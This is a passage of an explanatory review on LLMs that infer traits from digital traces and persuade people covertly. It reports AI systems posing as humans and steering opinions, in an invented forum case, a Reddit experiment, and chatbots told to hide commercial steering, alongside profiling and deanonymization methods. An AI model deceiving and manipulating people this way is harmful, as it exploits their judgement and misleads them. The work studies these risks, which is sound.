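# AI systems that infer personal traits from digital traces and influence people who think they are talking to humans

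## What is the concern, and which claims does it rest on?

Large language models (LLMs) are computer systems trained on large amounts of text to write, converse and follow instructions. They can also draw conclusions about people from their writing. Researchers and regulators worry that someone could combine these abilities by using an LLM to profile strangers from their public records, then to argue with them while they believe they are talking to another person.

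Take an invented case. A woman writes on a local forum that she will probably vote for a new property tax to pay for the town's buses. Her older posts are public too. In them she has complained about night shifts, asked what a care home costs, and joked about a television series that ended in 1994. Someone who wants the tax to fail has set up an LLM to read such posts, and from hers it infers that she is around fifty, leans to the centre-left without much enthusiasm, and worries about money and her mother. A few minutes later an account named Dave replies. Dave writes that he looks after his father, that he likes buses, and that the last tax rise cost him two months of home help. She asks a question and gets a kind answer at once. After six or seven messages she no longer knows how she will vote. Dave is the LLM, and the father does not exist. Researchers at the University of Zurich ran something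 close to this on the discussion site Reddit in 2024 and 2025, as Jaidka and Ahmed (2026) recount in *How Far Did They Go?*

The woman's posts are digital traces, the records people leave when they use digital services. Other examples are likes, purchases, browsing histories and chats. Estimating her age, politics and worries from her posts is trait inference. The story about the father is an example of tailoring, which means fitting a message to what the sender knows or guesses about the recipient. In political and commercial campaigns, this is usually called microtargeting. Dave is a covert AI, meaning an AI system talking with someone who hasn't been told it is a machine.

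*On the Conversational Persuasiveness of Large Language Models* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2024) defines persuasion as altering someone's "belief, position, or opinion on a specific matter", which covers both honest argument and trickery. Experimenters usually measure it as attitude change, by asking people how much they agree with a statement before and after they read a message or have a conversation.

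Manipulation is harder to define. A provisional definition is influence that works by bypassing or exploiting a person's judgement. Some researchers emphasise secrecy instead. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) defines AI manipulation as covert steering towards an objective hidden from the user, and *The Hidden Puppet Master* (2026) contrasts such steering with openly advocating a position that the listener can weigh on its merits. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a broad review of the evidence on AI risks, contrasts manipulation with "rational persuasion" by honest arguments, but notes that researchers disagree about the boundary between them. If Dave had offered only true facts and sound arguments, his hidden purpose would still make him a manipulator under the secrecy definition, but he might not be one under the provisional definition.

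### From Facebook likes to language models

The idea of profiling people from their digital traces to influence them predates LLMs. By 2015, psychologists had shown that a statistical model given 300 of a person's Facebook likes could judge that person's personality more accurately than their spouse could (Simchon, Edwards and Lewandowsky, 2024, *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting*). Personality here means the standard Big Five traits: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism.

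Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy in the British group SCL, tried to make a business of inferring personality traits from Facebook data and using them to target voters. The fullest account comes from the UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, or ICO (2020), which reviewed 700 terabytes of data. Aleksandr Kogan, an academic at Cambridge University, built a Facebook app with a personality quiz. About 300,000 people used it, and it also collected data about their Facebook friends, for a total of up to 87 million people by Facebook's estimate. Kogan used the quiz answers and Facebook likes to model the personality traits of both the users and their friends. His company sold the results to SCL. The two companies matched about 30 million people to American voter and consumer records by name, date of birth and location. SCL also computed other scores, such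 as partisanship, to group similar voters for advertising.

In 2019 the US consumer regulator, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), found that the firm had obtained the data by deception. Users of the app were assured that it would not collect their names or other identifying details, but it collected their Facebook IDs, which lead to their profiles. The FTC's July 2019 complaint describes the same steps, from likes to personality scores to voter records. There is little evidence on whether the profiles influenced any voter, and most of it is unfavorable to the firm.

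Cambridge Analytica's chief executive, Alexander Nix, claimed credit for Ted Cruz's win in the 2016 Iowa caucuses and Donald Trump's victory that year. NHPR's *What Did Cambridge Analytica Do During The 2016 Election?* describes a smaller role. The Cruz campaign sorted voters into six psychological profiles and used different approaches for, for example, "timid traditionalists" and "temperamental" voters, but it grew sceptical and abandoned the method after the South Carolina primary. According to a source close to the Trump operation, the Trump campaign did not use psychological profiling, and the firm's staff worked on fundraising, undecided voters and turnout. BuzzFeed News' *The Truth About The Trump Data Team*, based on interviews with 13 former employees, campaign staffers and rival consultants, also suggests that the Trump campaign did not use the psychological approach, and adds that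 the company never produced evidence that the approach works.

Campaign staff have reason to distance themselves from a scandal, so their denials are weaker evidence than an admission by Cambridge Analytica itself. Fortune's *Cambridge Analytica Wasn't Quite What It Claimed to Be* (2018) recalls that the firm's executives told the New York Times they did not use "psychographics" for Trump. They said this more than a year before the scandal of March 2018, and at the time they had a commercial reason to claim the opposite.

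The ICO's technical findings also support this. Cambridge Analytica relied mainly on widely available software. Its models had some success with the people whose data staff had used to train them, but were probably much less accurate for anyone else, and staff privately doubted the company's public boasts. The ICO suspected that some of Kogan's data had been used in the 2016 presidential campaign, but could not establish whether any specific campaigning used it. Simchon and colleagues write that Cambridge Analytica was also involved in the Vote Leave campaign for Brexit. The ICO, however, found no involvement in the referendum beyond early enquiries about the UK Independence Party's data, and noted that the data Kogan supplied concerned American voters. The ICO's account is preferable because it had access to the firm's own files.

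The affair is good evidence that a company could assemble personality profiles of millions of people without their knowledge, but it is weak evidence for or against the idea that such profiles can influence voters. In *Psychological Weapons of Mass Persuasion*, published in Scientific American, the psychologist Sander van der Linden distinguishes between trying to influence people and actually changing their votes.

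LLMs have made personalised influence easier to carry out. Cambridge Analytica's method needed a quiz, a mass data harvest, a modelling team and people to write the advertisements, and the advertisements could not answer questions. Salvi and colleagues say microtargeting had stayed small because of the cost of profiling individuals and writing for each of them. An LLM can do both and then hold a conversation, in which each reply from the other person is a new digital trace. Simchon and colleagues call the automated combination of inference and writing a "manipulation machine" that needs no human input once it is running.

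### What can stay hidden

The woman on the forum does not know that Dave is a machine, that whoever set it up wants the tax to fail, or that the system had read her old posts before it replied. Jaidka and Ahmed describe covert LLMs as those that operate without reliable disclosure "of automation or intent", which covers the first two facts but not the profiling. All three are worth distinguishing because an operator can hide any one of them and disclose the others.

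In *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) isolated the effect of hiding that a chatbot is an AI. They had the same chatbot argue for the same immigration policy, but it introduced itself to some participants as a human and to others as an AI. Telling people that they are dealing with an AI is called identity disclosure.

A user who knows that a shopping assistant is an AI may still not know that it has instructions to favour one brand. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026) tested chatbots that were told to steer consumers' choices and to conceal that they were doing so. The concealment made them less persuasive, but participants rarely noticed the steering. The remedy for a hidden aim is intent disclosure, which means telling people what the system's operator has set it up to make them believe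 or do.

Readers of an ordinary political advertisement can usually tell its purpose and don't mistake it for a message from a friend, but they may not know that a campaign chose that version to suit their personality. Profiling disclosure would tell them that the message was tailored using data about them, and which data. This does not necessarily remove the message's persuasive advantage. Carrella, Simchon and colleagues (2025) tested pop-up warnings of this kind in *Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage*.

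If the forum labeled Dave's account "automated," the woman would learn one of the three facts she was missing. She still wouldn't know who was paying for the account or why it kept bringing up elderly parents.

### The claims, and how each can fail

The full concern combines four claims: traits can be inferred from digital traces; tailoring a message to those traits makes it more persuasive; people do not notice that they are talking to a machine; and not knowing this either makes them easier to influence or wrongs them in itself. These claims are independent, and the concern changes depending on which of them is false. Public discussion tends to treat evidence for one as evidence for all.

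Inference can fail because the guesses are wrong, as the ICO suspected of Cambridge Analytica's models. A wrong guess can still harm the person it is about, but it does little to help the persuader. For example, the story about home help is wasted on a woman whose mother is in excellent health.

Even accurate guesses about people's traits may not help persuade them. In *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models*, Hackenburg and Margetts (2024) found that messages from GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, persuaded people, but tailored messages were no more persuasive than generic ones. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls the evidence on personalisation mixed, with some studies finding gains of about 3 percentage points and others finding small or null effects. If tailoring adds nothing, the case against gathering the data rests on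 privacy. The concern about covert AI remains, because an AI that people mistake for a human can still use the same good argument on everyone.

The claim that people don't notice they are talking to a machine depends more than the others on when it is tested, because a reply that was recognizably machine-written in 2022 may easily pass as human now. If people do notice, the machine is no longer concealed, though its profile of them and its purpose may still be hidden.

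The last claim combines a claim about effects with one about ethics. The claim about effects can be false even if all the earlier claims are true. Chen and colleagues found no detectable difference between the chatbot that called itself human and the one that called itself an AI. This result is only partly reassuring, because it suggests that the persuasive power does not come from the deception and therefore that labeling a chatbot as an AI will not remove it.

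The ethical claim does not depend on any effect size. Someone who believes the woman had a right to know what she was talking to will think Dave wronged her even if she votes as she had planned. Someone else may reply that an argument's quality depends on its reasons, not on who or what wrote it. An experiment cannot settle that dispute, but it can measure how much these systems influence people.

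### Small effects, low cost and large numbers

Many of the measured effects in this field are small, but the usual argument is that they matter when a campaign can repeat them cheaply on a very large number of people. The number of minds changed is the number of people reached multiplied by the share who change their minds. The cost per mind changed is the cost per person reached divided by that share.

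Van der Linden illustrates how a small effect can matter at scale with an experiment on 61 million Facebook users. Messages encouraging people to vote had an effect of about 0.39%, or some 282,000 additional votes, compared with the roughly 77,000 by which, on van der Linden's estimate, Hillary Clinton lost in 2016. But those messages asked people to turn out, which is easier than changing their minds, and Facebook itself delivered them. In a simulation closer to the present subject, Simchon and colleagues estimate that 2,490 more people out of 100,000 would be persuaded by political advertisements fitted to their personality. The simulation doesn't measure votes. It counts people as persuaded when their rating of how persuasive the advertisement is crosses the midpoint of a five-point scale. Simchon and colleagues defend such ratings by citing a correlation of 0.41 with attitudes or intentions,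 whereas Chen and colleagues cite work in which perceived and actual effectiveness rarely go together.

Chen and colleagues examine the costs more carefully. They start from an old point in political science, that a person must receive a message before accepting it, and note that nearly all research on LLMs ignores whether people receive the message. They bought advertisements on Meta's platforms inviting people to chat with a political chatbot, estimated the cost of the alternatives, and combined these costs with the effects from their own survey experiments.

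| Method | Cost per person reached | Assumed lasting effect | Cost per vote | Estimated votes within reach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot, through Meta advertisements | $3.68 | 5 points | $74 | no estimate |
| Chatbot, through Meta advertisements with a $1 reward | $2.64 | 5 points | $53 | 57,000, if 130 million adults saw the advertisement |
| Chatbot, through the paid survey site Prolific | $2.39 | 5 points | $48 | 5,500 |
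| Campaign video as a YouTube advertisement | $0.05 | 0.05 points | $100 | 21,000 from a month's campaign |

The chatbot looks cheaper per vote than the video, but that result depends heavily on one assumption. Chen and colleagues cut the video's effect to 1% of what they had measured in the survey, the lowest figure that any of their 12 experts gave, and left the chatbot's effect at 100%. With the experts' median estimate of 14%, the video costs about $7 per vote by the same calculation, and the chatbot is no longer cheaper.

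The breakdown of the $3.68 is a more robust finding. Running the LLM cost about five cents, and nearly all the rest was spent on getting someone to start talking. The 5-point effect came from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model that later ones have overtaken, but a more persuasive model does not by itself make it cheaper to get people's attention. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* also observes that cheap text does not make influence cheap, because distribution still costs money. It reports that real-world use of AI to influence people is documented but not yet widespread.

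An operator who uses covert AI to enter existing conversations avoids most of the recruiting cost in the table. Nobody had to pay the woman on the forum to talk to Dave, because she had already posted an opinion where people expect replies, and she took him for a neighbour. However, platforms may remove the accounts, and a forum has a limited number of people worth persuading. Chen and colleagues did not estimate the cost of this approach, but they mention that flooding social media might be more cost-effective than inviting people to chat.

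The smallest effect that matters also depends on what the operator wants. A campaign needs enough votes to change a result, but a swindler only needs to cover costs. If each conversation costs five cents, one theft of $1,000 in every 20,000 conversations would be enough, and no experiment could distinguish that success rate from zero. And if concealment wrongs a person in itself, the number of wrongs grows with the number of conversations, even if nobody's opinion changes.

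In politics, however, every side can afford to set up an LLM, including the supporters of the bus tax. People who hear competing views may be harder for any one source to persuade.

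## What can a model learn about a person from their digital traces?

In the invented bus tax case, Dave brought up home help because the system had guessed, from an old question about care homes, that the woman was worried about her mother. Psychologists and computer scientists were testing guesses of this kind well before LLMs could write a convincing reply. They found that software is good at guessing facts such as sex, age and home town, but much worse at guessing personality, which was the service Cambridge Analytica was selling.

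### Learning from likes

The older method needs a large group of people who have already described themselves. *Private traits and attributes are predictable from digital records of human behavior* (Kosinski, Stillwell and Graepel, 2013) drew its sample from myPersonality, a Facebook app that gave users a personality test and let them donate their data to research. The sample was 58,466 Americans with an average of 170 Facebook likes each.

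The researchers made a table with one row per person and one column for each of 55,814 things that people had liked, entering a 1 for each like and a 0 everywhere else. They compressed the columns into 100 summary scores using singular value decomposition, which picks out likes that tend to occur together. Then they fitted a regression for each trait, finding the weights on those scores that best reproduced what they already knew about the volunteers. They checked each regression on people they had not used to fit it. Anyone with the weights can then estimate a stranger's traits from likes alone.

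A like can predict a trait without having an obvious connection to it. Liking curly fries was among the best predictors of high intelligence. Fewer than 5% of the users labelled gay had liked an explicitly gay page, so the model relied mostly on weaker signs, such as liking Britney Spears.

For traits that divide people into two groups, accuracy was the chance that the model could correctly match two people, one drawn at random from each group, to their groups. Random guessing would score 50%. The model scored 95% for black and white Americans, 93% for men and women, 88% for gay and straight men, 85% for Democrats and Republicans, and 60% for whether a person's parents had separated before the person turned 21.

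The share of men flagged as gay who are gay can be far lower than the model's 88% score, because only 4.3% of the men in the sample were labelled gay. If the model's scores follow bell curves, a cutoff that wrongly flags one straight man in ten would correctly flag about 65% of the gay men, but fewer than a quarter of all the flagged men would be gay. Kosinski and colleagues warn that even an incorrect prediction could threaten someone's freedom or life.

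For traits measured on a scale, the researchers used the correlation coefficient, r, which is 0 when estimates and true scores are unrelated and 1 when they match perfectly. They got 0.75 for age, 0.43 for openness, 0.40 for extraversion and no more than 0.30 for the other three Big Five traits. In *Predicting individual-level income from Facebook profiles*, Matz, Menges and colleagues (2019) used the likes and posts of 2,623 Americans to predict income and got 0.43, in the same range as openness and extraversion.

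The best-known result of the older method compares a computer's personality judgements with those of people who know the person, including spouses. In *Computer-based personality judgments are more accurate than those made by humans* (2015), Youyou, Kosinski and Stillwell had 86,220 volunteers answer a 100-question personality test. Their model's estimates correlated with the volunteers' own answers at 0.56, against 0.49 for the judgements of Facebook friends. According to the University of Cambridge's *Facebook's Infection*, the model needed ten likes to judge personality more accurately than a work colleague, 70 to do better than a friend and 150 to do better than a parent or sibling. The comparison may overstate the computer's advantage, because the human judges answered only ten questions about the person, and a short form measures personality less precisely than a long one. But Youyou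 and colleagues also found that the computer's estimates predicted some life outcomes better than the volunteers' own answers did. Questionnaires are themselves imperfect measures of personality, and their errors affect every correlation in this field.

### What a correlation of 0.3 is worth

Many of the correlations below are near 0.3, which is hard to picture. Take two strangers at random and use the model's estimates to say which of them is more extraverted. If the real and estimated scores both follow a normal distribution (the bell curve), the chance of getting the order right is

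1/2 + arcsin(r)/π.

For r = 0.3 this is about 60%, when guessing would give 50%.

The formula has a geometric explanation. Let X be the difference between the two people's estimated scores and T the difference between their real ones, both rescaled to a standard deviation of 1. Then T = rX + √(1 − r²)·Y, where Y is noise unrelated to X. If we plot X and Y as a point on a plane, every direction from the centre is equally likely. The estimates give the wrong order only when X and T have opposite signs, which happens in two opposite wedges, each with an angle of arccos(r). The wedges cover a share arccos(r)/π of the circle, so the estimates give the right order with probability 1 − arccos(r)/π, which is the formula above.

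A 60% success rate is poor for understanding one particular woman on a forum, but a campaign with a long list of names can do somewhat better by targeting only the people with the most extreme predicted scores. With the same r of 0.3, about 71% of the people whom the model places in the top tenth for neuroticism are above average, and the other 29% get a message that was meant for more neurotic people.

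### Asking a language model to judge

The older method requires first collecting thousands of completed questionnaires. With an LLM, the user can skip this step, give the model a person's writing, and ask for a score on each of the five traits.

*Large language models can infer psychological dispositions of social media users* (Peters and Matz, 2024) tested whether GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 could infer personality from the last 200 status updates of each of 1,000 adults in the myPersonality data. The models read the updates in batches of 20 and gave ratings from 1 to 5, which were then averaged for each person. The correlation between these ratings and a 100-question personality test averaged 0.27 for GPT-3.5 and 0.31 for GPT-4. Twenty updates were enough for a good part of that accuracy.

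This is about as accurate as a model trained to infer personality. Simchon, Sutton and colleagues (2023), in *Online reading habits can reveal personality traits*, trained one on the comments of 1,105 Reddit users, and its inferences had an average correlation of 0.33 with questionnaire results. When they used the stories that people had read and commented on instead, the correlation was only 0.05. So people who read without posting reveal much less, at least to this method.

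*Inferring Personality From Social Media Activity Using Large Language Models* (Marengo, Montag and Settanni, 2025) tested the LLM approach more fully, using two years of Facebook posts from 1,214 Italians, mostly women and mostly aged 18 to 25. GPT-4o and Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro each rated every person's personality ten times for each year. Averaged over both years, the two models' ratings agreed well, with correlations from 0.58 for neuroticism to 0.83 for extraversion. Their combined ratings from one year correlated with those from the next at between 0.44 and 0.60. But even the best combination of models and years correlated with people's self-reports at only 0.13 to 0.23.

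The study's abstract gives higher correlations, 0.18 to 0.31, because Marengo and colleagues corrected for the unreliability of their questionnaire, which had only two questions per trait. The correction is reasonable in principle, but for agreeableness the two questions hardly measured the same thing (their internal consistency was 0.32, where 1 is perfect). Correcting for this raised the correlation from 0.14 to 0.24, and a figure that depends so much on the adjustment deserves little weight. The models explained 4% of the variance in openness by the usual definition, the square of the correlation. The study reports 72% because it compares the models with guesses drawn at random from anywhere on the seven-point scale.

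Strong agreement between the models does not show that they are accurate, because two LLMs trained on similar text may misjudge a writer in the same way. Peters and Matz found signs of this. Women scored higher than men on agreeableness and neuroticism on the questionnaires, but both GPT models rated women higher on every trait except neuroticism. An operator using those ratings to find the most extraverted people in a town would pick too many women.

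Their models were also less accurate for men than for women on conscientiousness, agreeableness and neuroticism, and GPT-3.5, though not GPT-4, was less accurate for older users on openness and conscientiousness. But the models ranked people about equally well within each sex and age group. Most of the bias therefore made a group's scores too high or too low overall, which someone with a few hundred completed questionnaires could correct. They could also correct for the models' tendency, found in both studies, to rate people as less agreeable and less conscientious than they rate themselves.

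### Asking the person

A chatbot can ask about things that a person's old posts may not cover. In *Large Language Models Can Infer Personality from Free-Form User Interactions*, Peters, Cerf and Matz (2024) had 566 Americans exchange 15 messages each with a chatbot built on GPT-4, then take a 60-question personality test. Some chatbots had instructions to infer the user's Big Five traits without revealing that they were doing so. Others had instructions just to get to know the user, and the rest had the standard instruction to be a helpful assistant. GPT-4 then rated each user's personality from the transcript.

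Correlations averaged 0.44 for the chatbots that secretly assessed people, 0.22 for those that chatted to get acquainted and 0.12 for the assistants. People found the secret assessment about as natural and pleasant as the friendly chat. The few differences in accuracy between demographic groups in this study were small, but the groups had too few people for this to be reassuring.

| What the judge had to go on | Correlation with the person's own answers | Chance of ranking two random people correctly |
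|---|---|---|
| Facebook likes, trained model | 0.56 | 69% |
| Acquaintance with the person, Facebook friend | 0.49 | 66% |
| Chat with a bot that was secretly assessing personality | 0.44 | 65% |
| Reddit comments, trained model | 0.33 | 61% |
| Facebook updates of myPersonality users, GPT-4 | 0.31 | 60% |
| Chat with a bot that was getting acquainted | 0.22 | 57% |
| Facebook posts of Italian users, two LLMs combined | 0.13–0.23 | 54–57% |
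| Chat with an ordinary assistant | 0.12 | 54% |

The rows come from different questionnaires and different people, so small gaps between them mean little. The gaps between the three chats are more informative because Peters and colleagues randomly assigned people to them and used the same LLM throughout. The correlation nearly quadrupled when only the conversation changed.

All of these LLMs are now old, and newer ones may infer more from the same text, though there is some reason to doubt that they will infer much more. GPT-4 showed no statistically significant improvement over GPT-3.5 on any single trait, and two rival models that largely agreed with each other were about equally far from people's own answers. If the posts themselves contain too little information, better interviews will help much more than a better model for reading posts. *Personality Inference From Semistructured Interviews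 Using Large Language Models* similarly summarizes the research as showing modest accuracy from social media posts and better results from long conversations.

A covert AI can therefore start a conversation with a poor profile and improve it as the conversation goes on. However, the participants knew they were talking to an AI, and might have revealed more or less to someone they believed was human. Whether a more accurate personality profile helps anyone persuade is a separate question.

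### Facts are easier than personality

A person's home town is a matter of fact, and people often reveal it without meaning to. *Beyond Memorization* (Staab, Vero and colleagues, 2023) describes a commuter who complains about waiting for a "hook turn" at an intersection. GPT-4 placed the writer in Melbourne because this way of turning across traffic is a peculiarity of that city.

Staab and colleagues collected 5,814 comments from 520 Reddit profiles and tested how well nine LLMs could infer eight personal attributes from them. GPT-4 did best, with 85.5% of its first guesses correct.

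| Attribute | GPT-4's first guess correct |
|---|---|
| Sex | 97.8% |
| Place of birth | 92.7% |
| Relationship status | 91.5% |
| Location | 86.2% |
| Age | 78.3% |
| Occupation | 71.6% |
| Education | 67.8% |
| Income | 62.5% |

The researchers estimate that the LLM did this at a hundredth of the cost of human readers and in a 240th of the time. They had spent about 112 hours on the profiles. Larger models also did better. The smallest version of Meta's Llama 2 scored 51% and the largest scored 66%.

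These percentages show that GPT-4 could find nearly everything a careful human reader could, though people often take them as the chance of guessing a fact about any Reddit user. The researchers chose forums where people were likely to reveal personal details. They had no self-reports to check against, so they treated as correct whatever they had worked out by reading the profile, sometimes with the help of a search engine. They kept only the 1,066 answers they felt fairly sure of, about two of the eight attributes per person, so the test did not cover the other six attributes of a typical user.

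Kosinski's data on likes allow a fairer comparison between predicting facts and predicting personality, since the people and the data are the same. Openness was the easiest personality trait to predict, at r = 0.43. Given one person from the more open half of the population and one from the less open half, a model with that correlation would correctly identify the more open one about 70% of the time, again assuming normal distributions. The figure was 93% for sex and 85% for party.

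Later studies extend the approach to other traces and find similar limits. *Assessing Capabilities of Large Language Models in Social Media Analytics* (April 2026) tested four LLMs on guessing people's occupations and interests from 50 tweets. Gemini did best. GPT-4o and DeepSeek did comparably well on broad categories but were less accurate on finer ones. For example, a model may correctly infer that someone works in health care but not whether she is a nurse.

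Even the advertisements a person sees can serve as a trace. In *When Ads Become Profiles* (2025), Gemini identified Australian users' age brackets from the advertisements shown to them with 41% accuracy, twice the rate achieved by always guessing the most common bracket. Its average error was less than one bracket. It identified the right political party for 42% of people, also well above the baselines. Both the LLMs and human readers had trouble with income. People don't write or choose the advertisements they see, so keeping quiet online doesn't protect them from this kind of inference.

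### From a pseudonym to a name

An operator who knows only a username is limited to what that account has posted. If the operator can link the username to a real name, they can also find the person's employment history and other accounts.

Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, tested whether LLM agents, which can search the web and take many steps on their own, could identify the people behind online accounts. For the main test, they chose 338 users of the technology forum Hacker News who had linked their accounts to their LinkedIn pages, and removed the links and other direct identifiers. The agent named 226 users (67%) correctly, named 25 wrongly and gave no name for the rest, so about 90% of the names it gave were right. Each attempt cost between $1 and $4. On two smaller sets of Reddit users, the agent identified 25% to 52% of people,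 and 72% to 90% of its answers were right.

Lermen and colleagues also ran a larger test without web search, in which the system had to match 987 LinkedIn profiles to the right accounts among about 89,000. When tuned so that 99% of its answers were correct, the system still matched 45% of the profiles, compared with 0.1% for a method from before LLMs.

People who link a forum account to a LinkedIn page aren't trying to hide, and the researchers acknowledge that they are probably easier to find than most. The researchers expect the agent to find a smaller share of people in practice, but argue that its rate of wrong guesses should stay about the same. Even so, its answers would become less trustworthy. If it still named 25 of 338 people wrongly but correctly identified only 50 instead of 226, a third of its answers would be wrong.

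It is also easier to identify people who post more. In a test that matched Reddit users only by the films they discussed, the system found 3% of those who had mentioned a single film in both places and 48% of those who had mentioned ten or more. The woman on the forum, with years of posts about her shifts and her mother, would be closer to the second group.

Identifying the person behind an account still costs $1 to $4 per profile, which is 20 to 80 times the cost of a conversation with a political chatbot (about five cents in Chen and colleagues' study). A campaign would have little reason to pay that for every voter, but the cost would be negligible to a fraudster or stalker with one target.

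### Chat logs

People now also leave traces when they talk to chatbots. They ask about symptoms, paste in work emails and describe quarrels, often at greater length than they would post in public. *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs* (2026) compared what LLMs could infer from the ChatGPT logs, Google searches and YouTube histories of 212 people in India. The study measured accuracy with F1, a score from 0 to 1 that penalises both missed and false labels. The ChatGPT logs gave the best results for education (0.78), age (0.54) and voting preference (0.52), while the Google and YouTube records were better for gender, religion and income.

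No single record was best for everything, and personal information was spread thinly through the chats. The LLM needed on average 12% of the ChatGPT log to settle on a person's gender, but only 7% of the YouTube searches. So chat logs are more informative than search histories in some respects and less in others. Most of the logs in such a study also come from everyday tasks, where Peters and colleagues found the weakest signs of personality.

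Character.AI is a companion chatbot service on which users talk with invented characters. These conversations can go on for weeks or months, and the company stores every exchange, according to TechSpot's *42 state attorneys general move to block Character.AI's sale of user chats* (2026). The company filed for bankruptcy in October 2026 and put its platform and the chats up for auction. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Chat Sale* (2026), which summarises a statement by California's attorney general, reports more than 21 million American accounts. According to that statement, the data links each chat to the user's profile and includes IP addresses and the risk scores that the company gave to users it had flagged. Some users, including minors, had confided in characters posing as therapists and doctors.

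The attorneys general of 41 states and the District of Columbia objected to Character.AI's plan to auction users' chats. Constantin (2026) reports in *Character.AI 'promised users they would never sell' data, AGs say* that they argued the company had promised never to sell users' data. More than 2.1 million of the accounts belonged to minors. Hong (2026) reports in *Character.AI will auction chats from 2.1 million minors' accounts Tuesday* that the first known bidder offered $10 million after existing for one day, and that the proposed deal put no privacy limits on the buyer. Giella (2026) quotes Maryland's attorney general in *List of States Sounding Alarm on AI Company Selling Kids' Data* as saying that children had trusted the chatbots with their "innermost thoughts and deepest fears".

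Character.AI announced in December 2026 that a buyer had won its platform at auction with a bid of more than $32 million, subject to court approval (*Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction*). The company says users' data will transfer with the platform, except for the accounts and data of under-18s.

There is no evidence that any bidder planned to use the chats to profile or persuade people. Role-play also makes traits harder to infer, since a user may give a character's age instead of their own. But a buyer would not need to infer much, because many users will have told the therapist characters directly about the kind of worries that Dave's operator had to guess from a question about care homes.

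## Does tailoring a message to a person make it more persuasive?

Dave's profile of the woman on the forum was useful only if the story about his father persuaded her more than the best argument he could have made without knowing anything about her, such as what the tax would cost an average household.

Many experiments on tailoring compare a message that fits the reader with one written for the opposite kind of person, not with a generic one. The first can be much more persuasive than the second even if it is no more persuasive than a generic message, because a message meant for someone else may put people off.

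### Advertisements matched to personality

The best-known evidence from before LLMs is a Facebook field experiment that the psychologist Sandra Matz and three colleagues published in 2017, which reached more than 3.5 million people. According to *Utilizing Social Media Data for Psychoanalysis to Study Human Personality*, the researchers predicted users' personalities, matched advertisements to their extraversion or openness, and reported that this affected what people bought.

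Purchases are better evidence than survey answers, but the way Facebook delivers advertisements is a serious problem for the comparison. An advertiser chooses an audience, and Facebook's software then selects who in that audience sees each advertisement, favouring people it predicts will respond. Because the software selects people separately for each advertisement, it may have shown the matching advertisements to keener buyers. Sales would then differ even if the wording made no difference, so the sales figures cannot show how much of the gap came from the match.

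Survey experiments avoid this problem because the researchers decide who sees which message. In *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale*, Matz, Teeny and colleagues (2024) had GPT-3 and ChatGPT write ads and political appeals for people with particular traits, and tested them on 1,788 people in seven studies. Of the 33 effects, 30 went in the expected direction and 20 were statistically significant.

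Most of those tests compared versions of a message written for different types of people. For example, participants saw one iPhone advertisement for outgoing people and another for reserved people, and the researchers checked whether extraverts had a stronger preference for the first. Only the last study included generic advertisements. Its 297 participants had already completed personality questionnaires, and ChatGPT wrote each of them an advertisement for a weekend in Rome and another for Nike sneakers, both tailored to their most extreme trait.

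People who first saw the tailored Rome advertisement said they would pay $117 more for the trip than people who first saw a generic one, on a scale that went up to $2,000. The gap was $58 when the researchers compared each person's answers to both versions. For the sneakers, neither comparison showed a significant gain. Matz and colleagues suggest that a trip gives the writer more to tailor than a pair of shoes does. Nobody had to pay the amount they named. In these studies, tailoring generally had stronger effects on how persuasive people found an advertisement than on how much they said they would pay.

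Simchon and colleagues tested tailoring to a single personality trait, openness, using political advertisements that British participants rated from 1 to 5. For real Facebook advertisements, each extra standard deviation of mismatch between the reader and the advertisement lowered the rating by 0.07 to 0.08 points. When GPT-3 rewrote each advertisement in two versions, one for open people and one for less open people, the effect was 0.01 points and was not quite statistically significant. With ChatGPT, the effect was 0.03 points.

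The effect may have shrunk because the real advertisements differed in subject as well as style. Open people tend to lean left, so they may have liked the "open" advertisements for their politics. The rewritten pairs made the same case in two styles, which removed most of the difference in subject, and tailoring the style then had very little effect.

Stafford, in *Our intuitions about political advertising are poor*, replotted these data and found that the differences between advertisements were far larger than the difference due to tailoring. A campaign would therefore gain more from finding its best advertisement than from fitting an average one to each reader. But the best advertisement is hard to identify. Stafford cites work by the political scientist David Broockman and colleagues in which political professionals were no better than the public at predicting which messages persuade.

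### A debate with GPT-4

Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025), in *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, tested tailoring in live conversation. They recruited 900 Americans for written debates on questions such as whether students should have to wear school uniforms. Each participant argued for a randomly assigned side, with four minutes for an opening, three for a rebuttal and three for a conclusion. Participants rated their agreement with the proposition from 1 to 5 before and after the debate.

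The researchers randomly varied whether the opponent was a human or GPT-4, whether the opponent received six facts about the participant, and whether the topic was one on which people tend to hold weak, moderate or strong opinions. This 2 × 2 × 3 design gives 12 conditions, with 50 debates in each. The six facts were gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation. Participants had just provided them in a questionnaire, so GPT-4 did not have to infer them from digital traces.

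The main result is the change in the odds that a participant ended up agreeing more with the opponent, compared with a debate against a human who did not have the facts.

| Opponent | Change in odds | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 with the six facts | +81.2% | +26.0% to +160.7% |
| GPT-4 without them | +21.9% | −16.2% to +77.3% |
| Human with the six facts | −15.7% | −42.2% to +23.0% |

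The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it does not happen. If 30% of people would finish a debate with a human above some level of agreement, the odds are 30/70, or 0.43. Multiplying them by 1.812, an 81% rise, gives 0.78, or a probability of 44%. That means 14 more people in every 100 would finish above that level.

The study's other headline figure comes from the same ratio, 1.812. When GPT-4 with the facts and a human were not equally persuasive, GPT-4 was more persuasive 64.4% of the time (1.812/(1 + 1.812) = 0.644).

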